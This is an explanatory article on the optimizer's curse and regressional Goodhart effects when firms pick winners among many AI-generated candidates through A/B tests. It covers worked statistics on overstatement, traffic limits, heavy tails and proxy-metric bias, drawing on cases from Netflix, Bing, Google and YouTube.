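# The optimizer's curse when firms choose among many AI-generated options

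## What the optimizer's curse is and where firms meet it

The optimizer's curse is the statistical tendency for an option chosen because it scored best to be worth less, on average, than its score. This happens even if every score is unbiased, meaning that repeated scoring of the same option would give the right value on average. Firms meet the effect when they choose among product changes, advertisements or strategies, and AI models give them many more options by writing hundreds of candidates.

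The decision analysts Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and introduced it with a small example. Three options are each worth zero. An analyst scores each one with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one, so about two thirds of the errors fall between −1 and 1. The highest of the three scores is 0.85 on average, and all of that is error because every option is worth zero. This average error is proportional to the standard deviation. If the errors in profit forecasts for three equally good projects have a standard deviation of $100,000, the project with the highest forecast will fall short of it by $85,000 on average.

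The estimates in this example are unbiased, since each error is as likely to be positive as negative before the scores come in. But a score can be high because the option is good or because the error is positive, and taking the highest score selects for both. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, makes this point about a manager who reads staff estimates. Positive and negative errors balance across all the estimates, but positive errors outnumber negative ones among the above-average estimates.

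A short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out next to the original example, shows how little the effect depends on the details. Write S for an option's score and M for its true value. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option that is really best. Then

S(w) − M(w) ≥ S(w) − M(b) ≥ S(b) − M(b).

The left inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the right one because w scored at least as high as b. The last term averages zero because the scores are unbiased and do not affect which option is b. So the average overstatement, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value, cannot be negative. This is true even if the errors are not independent and do not follow a bell curve.

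The size of the overstatement does depend on such things. For a given amount of error, it is largest when the three options are equally good, because no real difference separates them. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, but the 2006 paper reported the wrong averages. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changes the average overstatement from 0.22 to 0.54 at a distance of one standard deviation, and from 0.05 to 0.21 at two. The 0.85 for equal options is unchanged. Ben-Haim's notes reprint the uncorrected figures. Real differences between candidates therefore protect a firm much less than the original paper suggests. At a distance of one standard deviation, the best option wins 73% of the time, but the winner's score is still too high by more than half a standard deviation on average.

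Errors that all options share do not cause the optimizer's curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each score is too high or too low by the same fixed amount with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the firm picks an option with such a score. If both options always have the same error, the chosen score is too high only 50% of the time, and the overstatement averages zero. A sales forecast that enters every project's estimate in the same way may be badly wrong, but picking the project with the highest estimate does not add to that error.

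The statistician Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that taking the highest score need not be a bad decision. The error is in the estimate of how much the decision is worth. In the example with three equal options, picking the highest score loses nothing, because any choice would be equally good. This rule leads to worse choices when some scores are much noisier than others, because a mediocre option with a very noisy score can then outscore a good one.

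### Noise and metric error

Smith and Winkler define the true value as what an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. The actual study might be a $50,000 consulting job. In their setting, the true value is also what the decision maker wants. Firms that test products usually measure something narrower than what they want, so it helps to distinguish three quantities.

Suppose an online shop shows an advertisement to 10,000 people and counts clicks. The observed click rate is the score, S. The click rate that the shop would find with an unlimited audience is the true metric value, M. What the shop wants from the advertisement, say profit from customers who come back, is the intended value, T. With all three on a common scale,

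S − T = (S − M) + (M − T).

The term S − M is noise, and quadrupling the number of viewers cuts it roughly in half. The term M − T is metric error, which more viewers do not reduce. For example, if a misleading headline draws clicks from people who will never buy anything, increasing its views from ten thousand to ten million makes the estimate of its click rate more precise, but the rate stays just as high.

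Selection favours candidates with large positive noise or large positive metric error, but the two have different remedies. Noise explains why the overstatement grows with the number of candidates and why stopping a test early does harm. Statistical corrections for a winner's score also address noise. Metric error explains why choosing advertisements by clicks can fail even with perfect data, and why firms combine several metrics into one launch criterion or limit the harm a change may do elsewhere. Both problems arise when an AI system uses its own scores to guide a search. When one AI model judges the output of another, the main worry is metric error that the two models share.

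### How the idea developed

Economists first noticed the effect in capital budgeting. Keith Brown pointed out in 1974 that if a firm considers many investment projects and adopts a few, those few will tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across the full set. Projects with low projections never get built, so nobody sees the underestimates that would offset the overestimates. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies in which 80% thought revenue forecasts for proposed projects were overstated. Of these, 37% blamed intent and 36% inexperience. Selection would produce some of the same pattern even if forecasters were honest and experienced.

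Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, estimate how much of the disappointment comes from selection. They fitted a statistical model to 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure projects from 2000 to 2014, each with one to 33 alternatives. Using the model, they attribute about 24% of the total $2.77 billion cost overrun to systematic bias in the estimates and the rest to selection. The split depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody observes what the rejected alternatives would have cost. Still, it suggests that training forecasters to be less optimistic, or penalising them, would have removed only a small part of the disappointment.

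In 1984 the organisation theorists Harrison and March called the gap between what a decision maker expects and what follows "postdecision surprise". Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) illustrates their argument with a university department that is hiring. The more candidates it interviews, the better the person it hires, and the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations. Similarly, a firm that considers more AI-generated options can find a better one but overestimate it by more. Smith and Winkler gave the general proof, named the effect the optimizer's curse, and proposed a remedy that combines each estimate with prior knowledge, which lowers high scores (a form of shrinkage).

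A similar idea appears in work on Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the simplest variant regressional Goodhart: selecting on a measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. They model the measure as the goal plus a random error, as Smith and Winkler do. But they use "noise" for any gap between measure and goal, so regressional Goodhart covers metric error as well as noise in the narrower sense used here. Their other variants require something more, such as extreme values at which the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, or people who game the measure.

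The auction version is older than the optimizer's curse and easy to confuse with it. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described it in 1971. When several firms bid for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them, the firm with the most optimistic experts tends to bid highest and win a tract worth less than it thought. In an experiment that Thaler recounts, business students bid for jars worth $8.00. Their average estimate of the value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

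In an auction, rival bidders compete and their bids set the price, so the winner can lose money. A bidder who bids lower to allow for this will also win fewer auctions, so the right bid depends on what rivals bid. A firm that picks among its own candidates can mark down the winner's score without losing that candidate to a rival. Researchers on A/B testing nevertheless use both "winner's curse" and "optimizer's curse" for the firm's case, as Berman, Zhang and Zhao do in *Valuing Winners* (2026).

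### A/B tests and launch decisions

Many firms get their scores from A/B tests, which split users at random into two groups. The control group gets the current version of a product and the treatment group gets a changed one. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes a test on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which the control group saw advertisements in their usual form and the treatment group saw them with longer titles. Each user normally keeps the same version from visit to visit. Random assignment balances everything else that could affect behaviour. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains that this leaves only the change and random noise as possible causes of a difference between the groups.

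The standard error measures the typical size of that noise. Suppose a shop has 100,000 users in each group, and 5.0% of the control group and 5.2% of the treatment group buy something. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, a relative gain (or "lift") of 4%. If the shop reran the test many times with new users, the measured difference would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. This is the standard error, and the observed difference is about twice as large.

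Firms can turn this comparison into a rule by using statistical significance. The p-value is the probability that a change with no effect would produce a gain at least as large as the one observed, here about 2%. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) describes the usual rule, which is to launch the change if the p-value is below a threshold, typically 0.05. Berman and colleagues distinguish two settings. In one, the firm tests challengers against a well-tuned current version, and most of the challengers will have no effect. In the other, there is no current version, and the firm wants the best of the versions it tested.

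The p-value applies to one change, picked before anyone saw the data. If the shop instead runs ten such tests, with separate users, on ten changes that all do nothing, the best result will probably look like an improvement. By Smith and Winkler's figures, the best of ten equal options scores on average 1.54 standard errors above its true value. For this shop that is 0.15 percentage points, or an apparent lift of 3%.

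### From generation to report

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which AI-generated options pass through such tests. The steps follow a typical order, and each can introduce a different error.

1. An AI model generates candidates. At YouTube, agents built on Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code of the video recommender, at a pace on the order of a hundred experiments a week. Their instructions include the results of earlier candidates, so an error that raised an old score can shape the next proposals.
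2. A cheap evaluator screens the candidates. YouTube's agents mostly use a proxy metric, a quick stand-in for a slower measure, which they compute from stored user data. A candidate can survive this step because the proxy rates it above its worth to users, which is metric error.
3. An A/B test scores the survivors on the firm's official long-term measures, or "north star metrics". Noise enters because the number of users is finite, and metric error remains to the extent that even these measures miss what the firm wants.
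4. The firm launches the best candidate, at YouTube after engineers have reviewed the results. This choice turns noise that averaged zero across the candidates into an overstatement for the winner.
5. The firm reports the winner's score as the gain. The overstatement then passes into its record of what the change achieved.

If a firm screens candidates on stored data and then tests a single survivor on new users, the screening does not by itself inflate the A/B score, because the noise in the test is unrelated to why the candidate survived. The inflation comes from how the firm uses the A/B results, and a launch threshold is enough to cause it even with only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works through a case in which a firm tests a change that really lowers a metric by one point. The test's noise has a standard deviation of one point, and the firm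 adopts the change only if the score is positive. This happens about 16% of the time, and in those cases the noise averages 1.53 points, so the firm records a gain of about half a point for a change that lowers the metric by one.

A held-out test, on users whose data wasn't used to choose the winning option, gives an unbiased estimate of that option's performance on the metric. The firm has to report the estimate whatever it is, because keeping only the winners that do well a second time would reintroduce selection bias.

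## How the error grows with the number of candidates

When an AI model writes the candidates, a thousand cost little more than ten. The size of the real differences between candidates and the number of users who test each one determine how much a larger pool improves the winner and how much it inflates the winner's score. We assume for now that the metric measures exactly what the firm wants, so only noise can make a winner fall short of its score.

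### The best of N candidates

Suppose the candidates' true metric values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Each test adds independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation e. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). If w is the best-scoring of N candidates, its expected score is

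E[S(w)] = k(N) · √(s² + e²).

Here k(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It equals N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx, where φ(x) is the density of one draw at x and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the probability that the other N − 1 draws all fall below x.

This integral has no simple closed form, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its value as 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. An approximation by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, gives 3.24 for 1,000. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculate 3.85 for 10,000 draws and 4.86 for a million. They advise against the popular shortcut √(2 ln N), which is much too high at realistic sizes (2.80 instead of 2.25 for 50 draws). Because the tail of a normal distribution thins out ever faster, going from 10,000 candidates to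 a million adds only about one standard deviation to the best score.

Among candidates with the same score, true value and noise contribute on average in proportion to their variances, so the real share of the score is

r = s² / (s² + e²).

This is the reliability of the scores. The same share applies to the winner, because the losers' scores contain no further information about the winner's true value once its own score is known. Hence

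E[M(w)] = r · k(N) · √(s² + e²) = k(N) · s² / √(s² + e²),

and the rest of the score is the expected overstatement, k(N) · e² / √(s² + e²). Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, writes the overstatement as k(N) · e · √(1 − r), which shows its upper limit. If all candidates are equally good, r is zero and the overstatement is k(N) · e. Smith and Winkler's 0.85 for three equal options is k(3).

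*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives the same split and tests it on data. Language models rewrote instructions in sets of four. The researchers picked the best rewrite in each set using a small number of questions and measured its lead over the average rewrite. They then estimated its real lead using other questions. Across nine settings with 8 to 256 questions, the ratio of the real lead to the measured lead differed from the calculated reliability by 0.064 on average. With 16 questions, the real lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured one. The formula overestimated the ratio in settings where a few rewrites had extreme effects, which a normal distribution does not account for.

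### More candidates at the same noise

Suppose a firm's candidates have true effects with a standard deviation of 0.5, measured as percent lift in some metric, and its tests have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The reliability is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. With 10 candidates, the highest-scoring one scores 1.72 on average, but its true effect averages only 0.34. With 1,000 candidates, those averages rise to 3.62 and 0.72.

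Testing a hundred times as many candidates roughly doubles both the winner's true value and the overstatement, which rises from 1.38 to 2.90 points. The overstatement remains 80% of the score, but a firm that uses the score in its budget will miss by about twice as many points. The wider search is still worthwhile if tests are free, since the firm gets a better product.

Other changes can raise the winner's true value more than a larger N does. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, explain that the quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and their variance. When the firm has to find the best idea by testing, noise also matters. The winner's true value is the average of all candidates plus k(N) · s · √r, and a larger spread s also raises r. If the spread doubles from 0.5 to 1, the best of 10 is worth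 1.09 instead of 0.34, a bigger gain than the firm would get from a hundred times as many candidates with the original spread. A higher average raises the true value and the score by the same amount, so it leaves the overstatement unchanged.

More users per test also help. With four times as many users, the noise falls from 1 to 0.5 and the best of 10 is worth 0.54. Testing 100 candidates at the original noise would give about the same value (0.56) but take ten times as many users rather than four times.

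### More candidates from the same traffic

Most firms cannot add users whenever they add candidates. Suppose a fixed number of users is available and each candidate gets an equal share. The noise variance per candidate then rises in proportion to N. If the noise would be 0.1 with all users on one candidate, it is 0.1 · √N with N candidates, and the winner's expected true value is

k(N) · s² / √(s² + 0.01 · N).

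With s = 0.5 as before, this gives the following averages.

| Candidates | Noise per candidate | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 22 | 0.47 | 1.31 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 10.38 | 0.25 | 10.12 |

The winner's true value peaks near 0.70 at 20 to 25 candidates. Up to that point, the noise is smaller than the real differences between candidates, and the gain from adding more outweighs the loss of precision. Beyond it, the denominator grows almost like √N while k(N) barely increases. The peak is quite flat, and any number of candidates between 10 and 50 gives about 0.65 or more. But at 1,000 candidates, the choice is so close to random that the winner is worth less than the better of two well-tested candidates (0.27).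 Its score is above 10, however, so a manager who sees only the scores would conclude that the widest search worked best.

The best number of candidates rises with traffic. If the firm had a hundred times as many users, the best number would be roughly 600, and the winner would be worth about 1.39, twice as much as before.

These figures assume a single round of testing with equal groups and a control group large enough that its noise is negligible. If each candidate instead needs its own control group, which takes half of its users, the noise doubles and the peak drops to about 0.48, at 10 or 11 candidates. If all candidates share a control group, its noise shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't add to the average overstatement, but it makes the winner's measured lift less certain.

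A single round with equal groups also assigns as many users to weak candidates as to good ones. A firm can drop the weakest candidates early, or screen them before any user sees them. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes such a combination for AI-made advertisements, in which a predictive model helps produce a short list and online tests pick from it. The fall in the table therefore applies to the number of candidates tested together, and a firm may safely generate many more if it screens them reasonably well.

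The peak also depends on the firm launching only one winner, as it normally would with a thousand versions of one headline. But a thousand small changes to different parts of a product can all go live. If their gains add up and the firm launches every candidate with a positive score, the formulas give a total gain of 3.2 points with 22 candidates and 31 points with 1,000, although each launch contributes less. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with data from Netflix and concludes that if tests cost nothing, firms should test many more ideas with fewer users each.

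### Near-copies, harmful candidates and unequal noise

AI-generated candidates often resemble one another. Terwiesch and colleagues compared GPT-4's ideas with students' ideas for products that would cost college students less than $50. The AI ideas did better on average when potential customers rated how likely they were to buy, and they were seven times as likely to be among the top 10%. But they were also closer to one another in meaning. Newer models, prompts that assign varied personas, and pooling ideas from several vendors' models all reduced this similarity. Generating more ideas also helped, because the AI ideas covered more of the range of possible ideas as their number rose from 100 to 1,000.

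Candidates with similar wording can still differ in value, since a small change to a checkout page can matter a lot. But if their true values are similar too, picking the best gains less, and the overstatement does not shrink. Suppose three quarters of the variance in true value is common to the whole batch because all candidates are variations on one idea. This common part raises or lowers every candidate equally, so picking the best cannot improve it. Only the remaining quarter counts as s² in the formula. With noise of 1, the best of 1,000 is then worth 0.20 on average instead of 0.72, while the overstatement rises slightly, from 2.90 to 3.14.

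In the extreme case, 1,000 candidates consist of 20 ideas in 50 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference. The effective number of candidates is then 20, and even perfect tests could find only the best of 20 ideas, worth 0.93, compared with 1.62 for the best of 1,000 different ideas. A firm that notices this can pool the users of all 50 wordings, which cuts the noise per idea from 1 to 0.14. Its winner will score 0.97 and be worth 0.90, more than the 0.72 it would get from 1,000 different ideas with the same number of users.

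The average candidate may also do harm. Sudijono and colleagues think it realistic to assume an average effect of zero or below for mature products, where teams have already made the easy improvements. In the language-model experiments, after the first rewrite of a crude instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were improvements. A negative average μ lowers the winner's score and its true value by the same amount. If μ is −0.5 in the example with constant noise, the best of 10 scores 1.22 but is worth −0.16, so a firm that always launches the winner loses on average. It takes about 50 candidates for the winner to be better, on average, than the current version. With 1,000, the winner scores 3.12 and is worth 0.22.

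The firm can avoid the losses by keeping the current version unless the winner's score is high enough. A candidate with score S has an expected true value of μ + r · (S − μ), and this is positive if

S > −μ · e² / s².

In the example, the bar is a lift of 2%. If the firm knows μ, s and e, the bar does not depend on N, because a given score is equally good evidence whether the firm tested ten candidates or a thousand. Firms have to estimate these quantities from earlier tests, and they use the same information to correct a winner's score. Launching every winner with a positive score is right only if the average candidate is harmless.

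Noise may also differ between candidates, for example because some tests had fewer users. Suppose ten candidates have noise of 1 and ten others, with equally varied true values, have noise of 0.2. The top scorer in the noisy group has an average score of 1.72 and an average true value of 0.34, while the top scorer in the precise group averages 0.83 and 0.71. The highest score overall will usually come from the noisy group, although the precise group's top scorer is worth about twice as much on average. Arbuzov uses this effect to explain why small units, such as small schools or hospitals, tend to fill both the top and the bottom of rankings. If a firm lets each team decide how long to test and ranks all results by raw lift, it will favour the teams with the shortest tests.

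### When a few true effects are very large

So far, all effects and errors have followed normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. For some products, however, most changes do almost nothing and a few matter enormously. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a firm should run many small tests or a few large ones in such cases.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues measure how fat the tail of the distribution of effects is by a coefficient α. For large x, the share of ideas with an effect larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), so a small α means that huge effects are relatively common. In their model the average idea is slightly harmful, tests cost nothing, and the firm can launch every idea that looks good. They prove in *A/B Testing* (2018), an earlier draft, that the best testing strategy changes at α = 3. Below 3, the firm should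 test every idea, with the same number of users for each if users are scarce. Above 3, if users are scarce, it should test only a few ideas.

The draft gives a rough argument for the number 3. A test with n users has noise proportional to 1/√n. Suppose the firm launches only ideas that score far above the noise. It will then catch nearly all effects larger than some multiple of 1/√n, and with a tail of this kind those effects are together worth an amount proportional to n^((α−1)/2). Now let the firm run twice as many tests with half as many users each. The total value changes by a factor of

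2 · (1/2)^((α−1)/2) = 2^((3−α)/2).

This is a gain of 41% for α = 2, no change for α = 3, and a loss of 29% for α = 4. With fat tails, most of the value lies in a few outliers that even a small test can detect, so it helps to test more ideas. With thin tails, a small test is nearly useless because its result is too noisy to overturn the expectation that the idea does slight harm.

The draft's estimates come from about 1,500 tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing, averaging 19 million users each. For the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was about 1.15. The researchers calculate that running 20% more tests, each with a smaller sample, would have raised the expected gain by 18%. But α was about 4 for two long-run measures of engagement, which Bing's engineers considered more important, so the case for many small tests is doubtful for those measures.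 Azevedo and colleagues also warn against applying their estimates to smaller or newer products.

Thin tails favor few tests only when users are scarce. Sudijono and colleagues assume normal effects, but with 250 million users they still recommend more and smaller tests than Netflix ran. For a firm that can launch only one winner, fat tails should also loosen the fixed-traffic limit of 20 to 25 candidates. If a single outlier holds most of the value, the firm loses little by giving up the runners-up, and a larger field is more likely to contain that outlier.

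### When a few errors are very large

Fat tails in the errors have the opposite effect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. They keep only options that score above a threshold and ask how the average true value changes as the threshold rises. Picking the best of more candidates is much like raising the threshold. They study language models trained on a flawed reward, where the error comes from the metric rather than from noise, but the mathematics applies to any independent error.

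The average true value of the selected options depends on how heavy the tails of the error and the true values are. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential curve, as a normal tail is, and the true values have no upper limit, this average grows without bound as selection becomes stricter. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the true values is sufficiently thinner, it falls back toward the average of all options, however high the selected options score.

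When errors are normal, a very large error is so improbable that a candidate with a very high score most likely has both a fairly large error and a fairly high true value. The true value contributes a fraction r, the reliability, of that score, so the real share of the winner's score stays constant as the number of candidates grows. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is far more likely to come from an enormous error alone, so the true values of the top candidates are no better than anyone else's.

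Sampling noise in a test with millions of users is close to normally distributed, so it seldom causes this problem. A small test that measures revenue is more vulnerable, because one huge order can move the average. Faults in the test also cause extreme errors, and adding users does not remove them. Azevedo and colleagues mention failures of random assignment, and changes that seem to raise engagement only because they make clicks easier to record.

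Testing more candidates makes a rare fault more likely to decide the winner, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one test in 1,000 has a fault that adds 10 points to its score, and everything else is as in the example with s = 0.5 and e = 1. Among 10 candidates, the chance of any fault is 1%, and the winner's average true value is still about 0.34. Among 1,000 candidates, the chance is 63%, and a faulty candidate almost always wins if there is one. The faults lower the winner's average true value from 0.72 to about 0.3, which is less than with 10 candidates. If the faults also varied widely in size, the candidate with the largest fault would win even when several were faulty.

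An extreme score may therefore be the rare big success that justifies testing many ideas, or it may be a fault in the test. A firm that counts faults as successes will also conclude that its true effects have fat tails. For this reason, Azevedo and colleagues discarded every test that showed signs of trouble before they estimated α. A second test on new users can distinguish a real effect from chance, but a recording fault will usually recur, so engineers also have to check the test itself, starting with whether the two groups have the expected sizes.

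## Errors in the metric itself

With unlimited users for every test, only metric error could make a winner disappoint. The true metric value is a sum,

M = T + B,

where T is the intended value and B is the metric error. This has the same form as a score made up of true value and noise, so the same formulas apply. If T and B are independent and normal, each with mean zero and standard deviation one, M has a standard deviation of √2. The best of 1,000 candidates then has an M of 3.24 · √2, or about 4.6, on average. T and B contribute about 2.3 each, so the firm gets half of what the metric shows.

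A repeat test on new users will confirm the 4.6. The noise will change, but B will stay the same because it depends only on the candidate and the metric.

If the test also adds noise with a standard deviation of one, the winner's score averages 5.6, with T, B and noise contributing 1.9 each. A repeat test gives 3.7 on average. The firm learns from the drop that a third of the original score was noise and may trust the remaining 3.7, but only half of that is intended value. With a hundred times as many users, the firm would pick a winner with an average T of 2.3 instead of 1.9, but adding even more users would not improve on that. To separate T from B, the firm needs a measurement whose errors have other causes, such as refunds, a survey, or the same users' behavior a year later.

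More data can even increase the number of bad launches. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) simulates a firm that launches every change with a significant gain in a proxy metric. If the firm tested the north star metric directly at the 5% significance level, it would launch 5% of the changes that do nothing for the north star. It launches more of them when it tests the proxy, and the share rises with the number of users unless the two metrics agree perfectly. With Chou's settings and a correlation of 0.8 between the true effects on the two metrics, the share works out at about 28% with 1,000 users per group and 45% with 20,000. The share rises because these changes have real effects on the proxy, half of them positive, and a larger test detects more of those effects.

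### When selection lowers the intended value

If T and B are independent, a wider search still raises T, though by less than M. The result can be worse if candidates with large metric errors tend to be the bad ones. For normal T and B, the winner's expected intended value is

E[T(w)] = k(N) · (Var(T) + Cov(T, B)) / √(Var(T) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(T, B)).

This is negative if Cov(T, B) < −Var(T), meaning the covariance is negative and larger in size than the variance of T. Choosing by the metric then makes the firm worse off than choosing at random, and the loss grows with the number of candidates.

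For example, a shop picks headlines by clicks. Headlines differ in real appeal, q, and exaggeration, x, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of one. A point of real appeal adds one point to both the click metric and the intended value. A point of exaggeration adds two points to the click metric but subtracts one from the intended value, through returned goods and lost customers. The intended value is therefore T = q − x and the click metric is M = q + 2x, so B = M − T = 3x. The variance of T is 2 and its covariance with B is −3, so the condition holds.

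The best of 10 headlines has an M of 3.4 and a T of −0.7. The best of 1,000 has an M of 7.2 and a T of −1.4. The winner among 1,000 has 1.4 points more real appeal than the average headline, but also 2.9 points more exaggeration. If real appeal varied twice as much, the winner's T would be +2.3. The pool would contain the same dishonest headlines, but good ones would beat them more often.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a simpler sufficient condition for the normal case, which is that selecting on the metric raises the goal as long as the goal varies more than the metric error. This follows from the formula because the covariance between the goal and the error can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. Heavy-tailed errors, as in the analysis by Kwa and colleagues, can do harm without any such covariance. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to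 value alignment* (2024), a power-law error with a thicker tail than the goal makes the metric and the goal negatively correlated among the top scorers.

A firm cannot check either condition from its scores, because each score is only the sum of T and B. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. In the example with independent T and B, the correction halves M. But the firm has to know how much T and B vary to calculate it, and halving every candidate's M does not change which candidate scores highest.

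### Where metric error comes from

Much of the error arises because tests are short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Tests typically last three days to three months, but the platforms care about results over quarters or years. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs.

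The size of an effect often changes over time. Users try out whatever is new, and this novelty effect wears off. At Pinterest, a test of badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. If Pinterest wanted lasting use, 4.5 of the 7 percentage points were metric error. Effects can also grow. When the internet radio service Pandora varied the amount of advertising, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

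Reversals do occur when a change affects the quality of content, and a firm that chooses by early results can then pick the wrong version. Facebook turned off some quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, which cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but raised it after three months.

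Sigerson and colleagues suspect that the published literature overstates reversals because reversals make interesting stories. But they note that teams usually stop tests early if the effects are very large in either direction, so the long-run evidence comes mostly from changes with moderate effects. That evidence is therefore less reassuring about the top scorer among 1,000 candidates, whose early effect will be unusually large.

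Google's search advertising team studied a slower process, in which users learn to ignore ads that annoy them. A page with more ads gets more ad clicks at first, but if the ads are poor, users become less willing to click on any ad. The team calls this ads blindness. Good ads make users more willing to click.

This learning is hard to measure while the two groups see different ads, because the direct effect of the ads is much larger. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two solutions in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The simpler one is to show both groups the same ads for a period after the test. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what users learned earlier. The other gives results while the test is still running. Each day, the team shows the new version to a fresh random set of users for that day only and compares them with users who have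 seen it for weeks. Both sets see the same ads that day, so a difference again shows learning.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new level across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each study usually took about three months. They attribute this change to the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked. Short tests might well have favored more ads, but Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years, and the team reports that both users and the business benefited.

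Some outcomes never enter the data. As Hohnhold and colleagues point out, a test that randomizes users does not show how advertisers or publishers will react. It also leaves out people who did not visit during the test and harm to anyone outside the firm.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Most firms can't run every test for a year, so they look for a proxy metric that predicts the north star metric. The obvious method is to collect past tests, plot each test's effect on the proxy against its effect on the north star, and fit a line. A clear upward slope suggests a good proxy.

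This method makes proxies look better than they are, because both effects come from the same users. If by chance the treatment group contains more heavy users, it will have more clicks and also higher retention, even if the change did nothing. Cunningham (2023), in *Experiment Interpretation and Extrapolation*, sets out the bias, which Cunningham and Josh Kim had analysed in an earlier working paper. Let p and y be a test's true effects on the proxy and the north star, and u and v the noise in each. The fitted slope is

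(Cov(p, y) + Cov(u, v)) / Var(p + u).

The firm wants only the part with Cov(p, y). Cunningham simulated 20 tests with a million users each. Both groups in each test got the same version, and the noise in the two metrics had a correlation of 0.8. The slope was still about 0.8, although no test had any effect.

Shared noise can also make a harmful proxy look useful. Suppose the true effects on clicks and retention each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.3, because many changes gain clicks through clickbait. If the noise in each metric has a standard deviation of 2 and the two noise terms have a correlation of 0.5, the fitted slope of retention on clicks is +0.34. Adding more tests of the same size would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its sign.

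Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show the bias in 96 comparisons at Netflix. With one million users per experiment, the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. They correct for this by estimating the noise covariance from data on individual users and subtracting it, which reduced the median bias by about 63%. A firm can also split each test's users into two random halves and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the north star in the other, so that the noise in the two estimates is unrelated.

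The same kind of split can be used to compare whole launch rules. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) compared rules by how much each would have raised the north star metric across 123 past Netflix tests. They measured each winner's value on held-out users, because reusing the users whose data selected it can also favor a bad proxy whose noise is strongly correlated with the north star metric's noise.

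The researchers compared Netflix's existing proxy with a new one, and with an either-proxy rule, under which Netflix would launch the version with the highest gain in the new proxy if either proxy showed a significant effect. Without the split, the either-proxy rule looked far better than the new proxy alone, but with the split the two were about equal. The researchers estimated that the either-proxy rule would have raised total gains by 33% over the existing proxy, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and Netflix adopted the rule. The 33% estimate may itself be somewhat high, because they had tried several other rules on the same tests.

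Even a well-chosen proxy has some metric error, and Chou (2026) suggests relying on the proxy less as tests get larger. In 15 Netflix tests, clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays, the outcome the team wanted to improve. The best mix of the two used only clicks in tests with fewer than about two million users per group, but gave clicks a weight of 52% at five million users and about 10% at 25 million. Clicks alone still did better than plays alone at every size in the data, so an imperfect proxy can be more useful than a noisy measure of the intended outcome.

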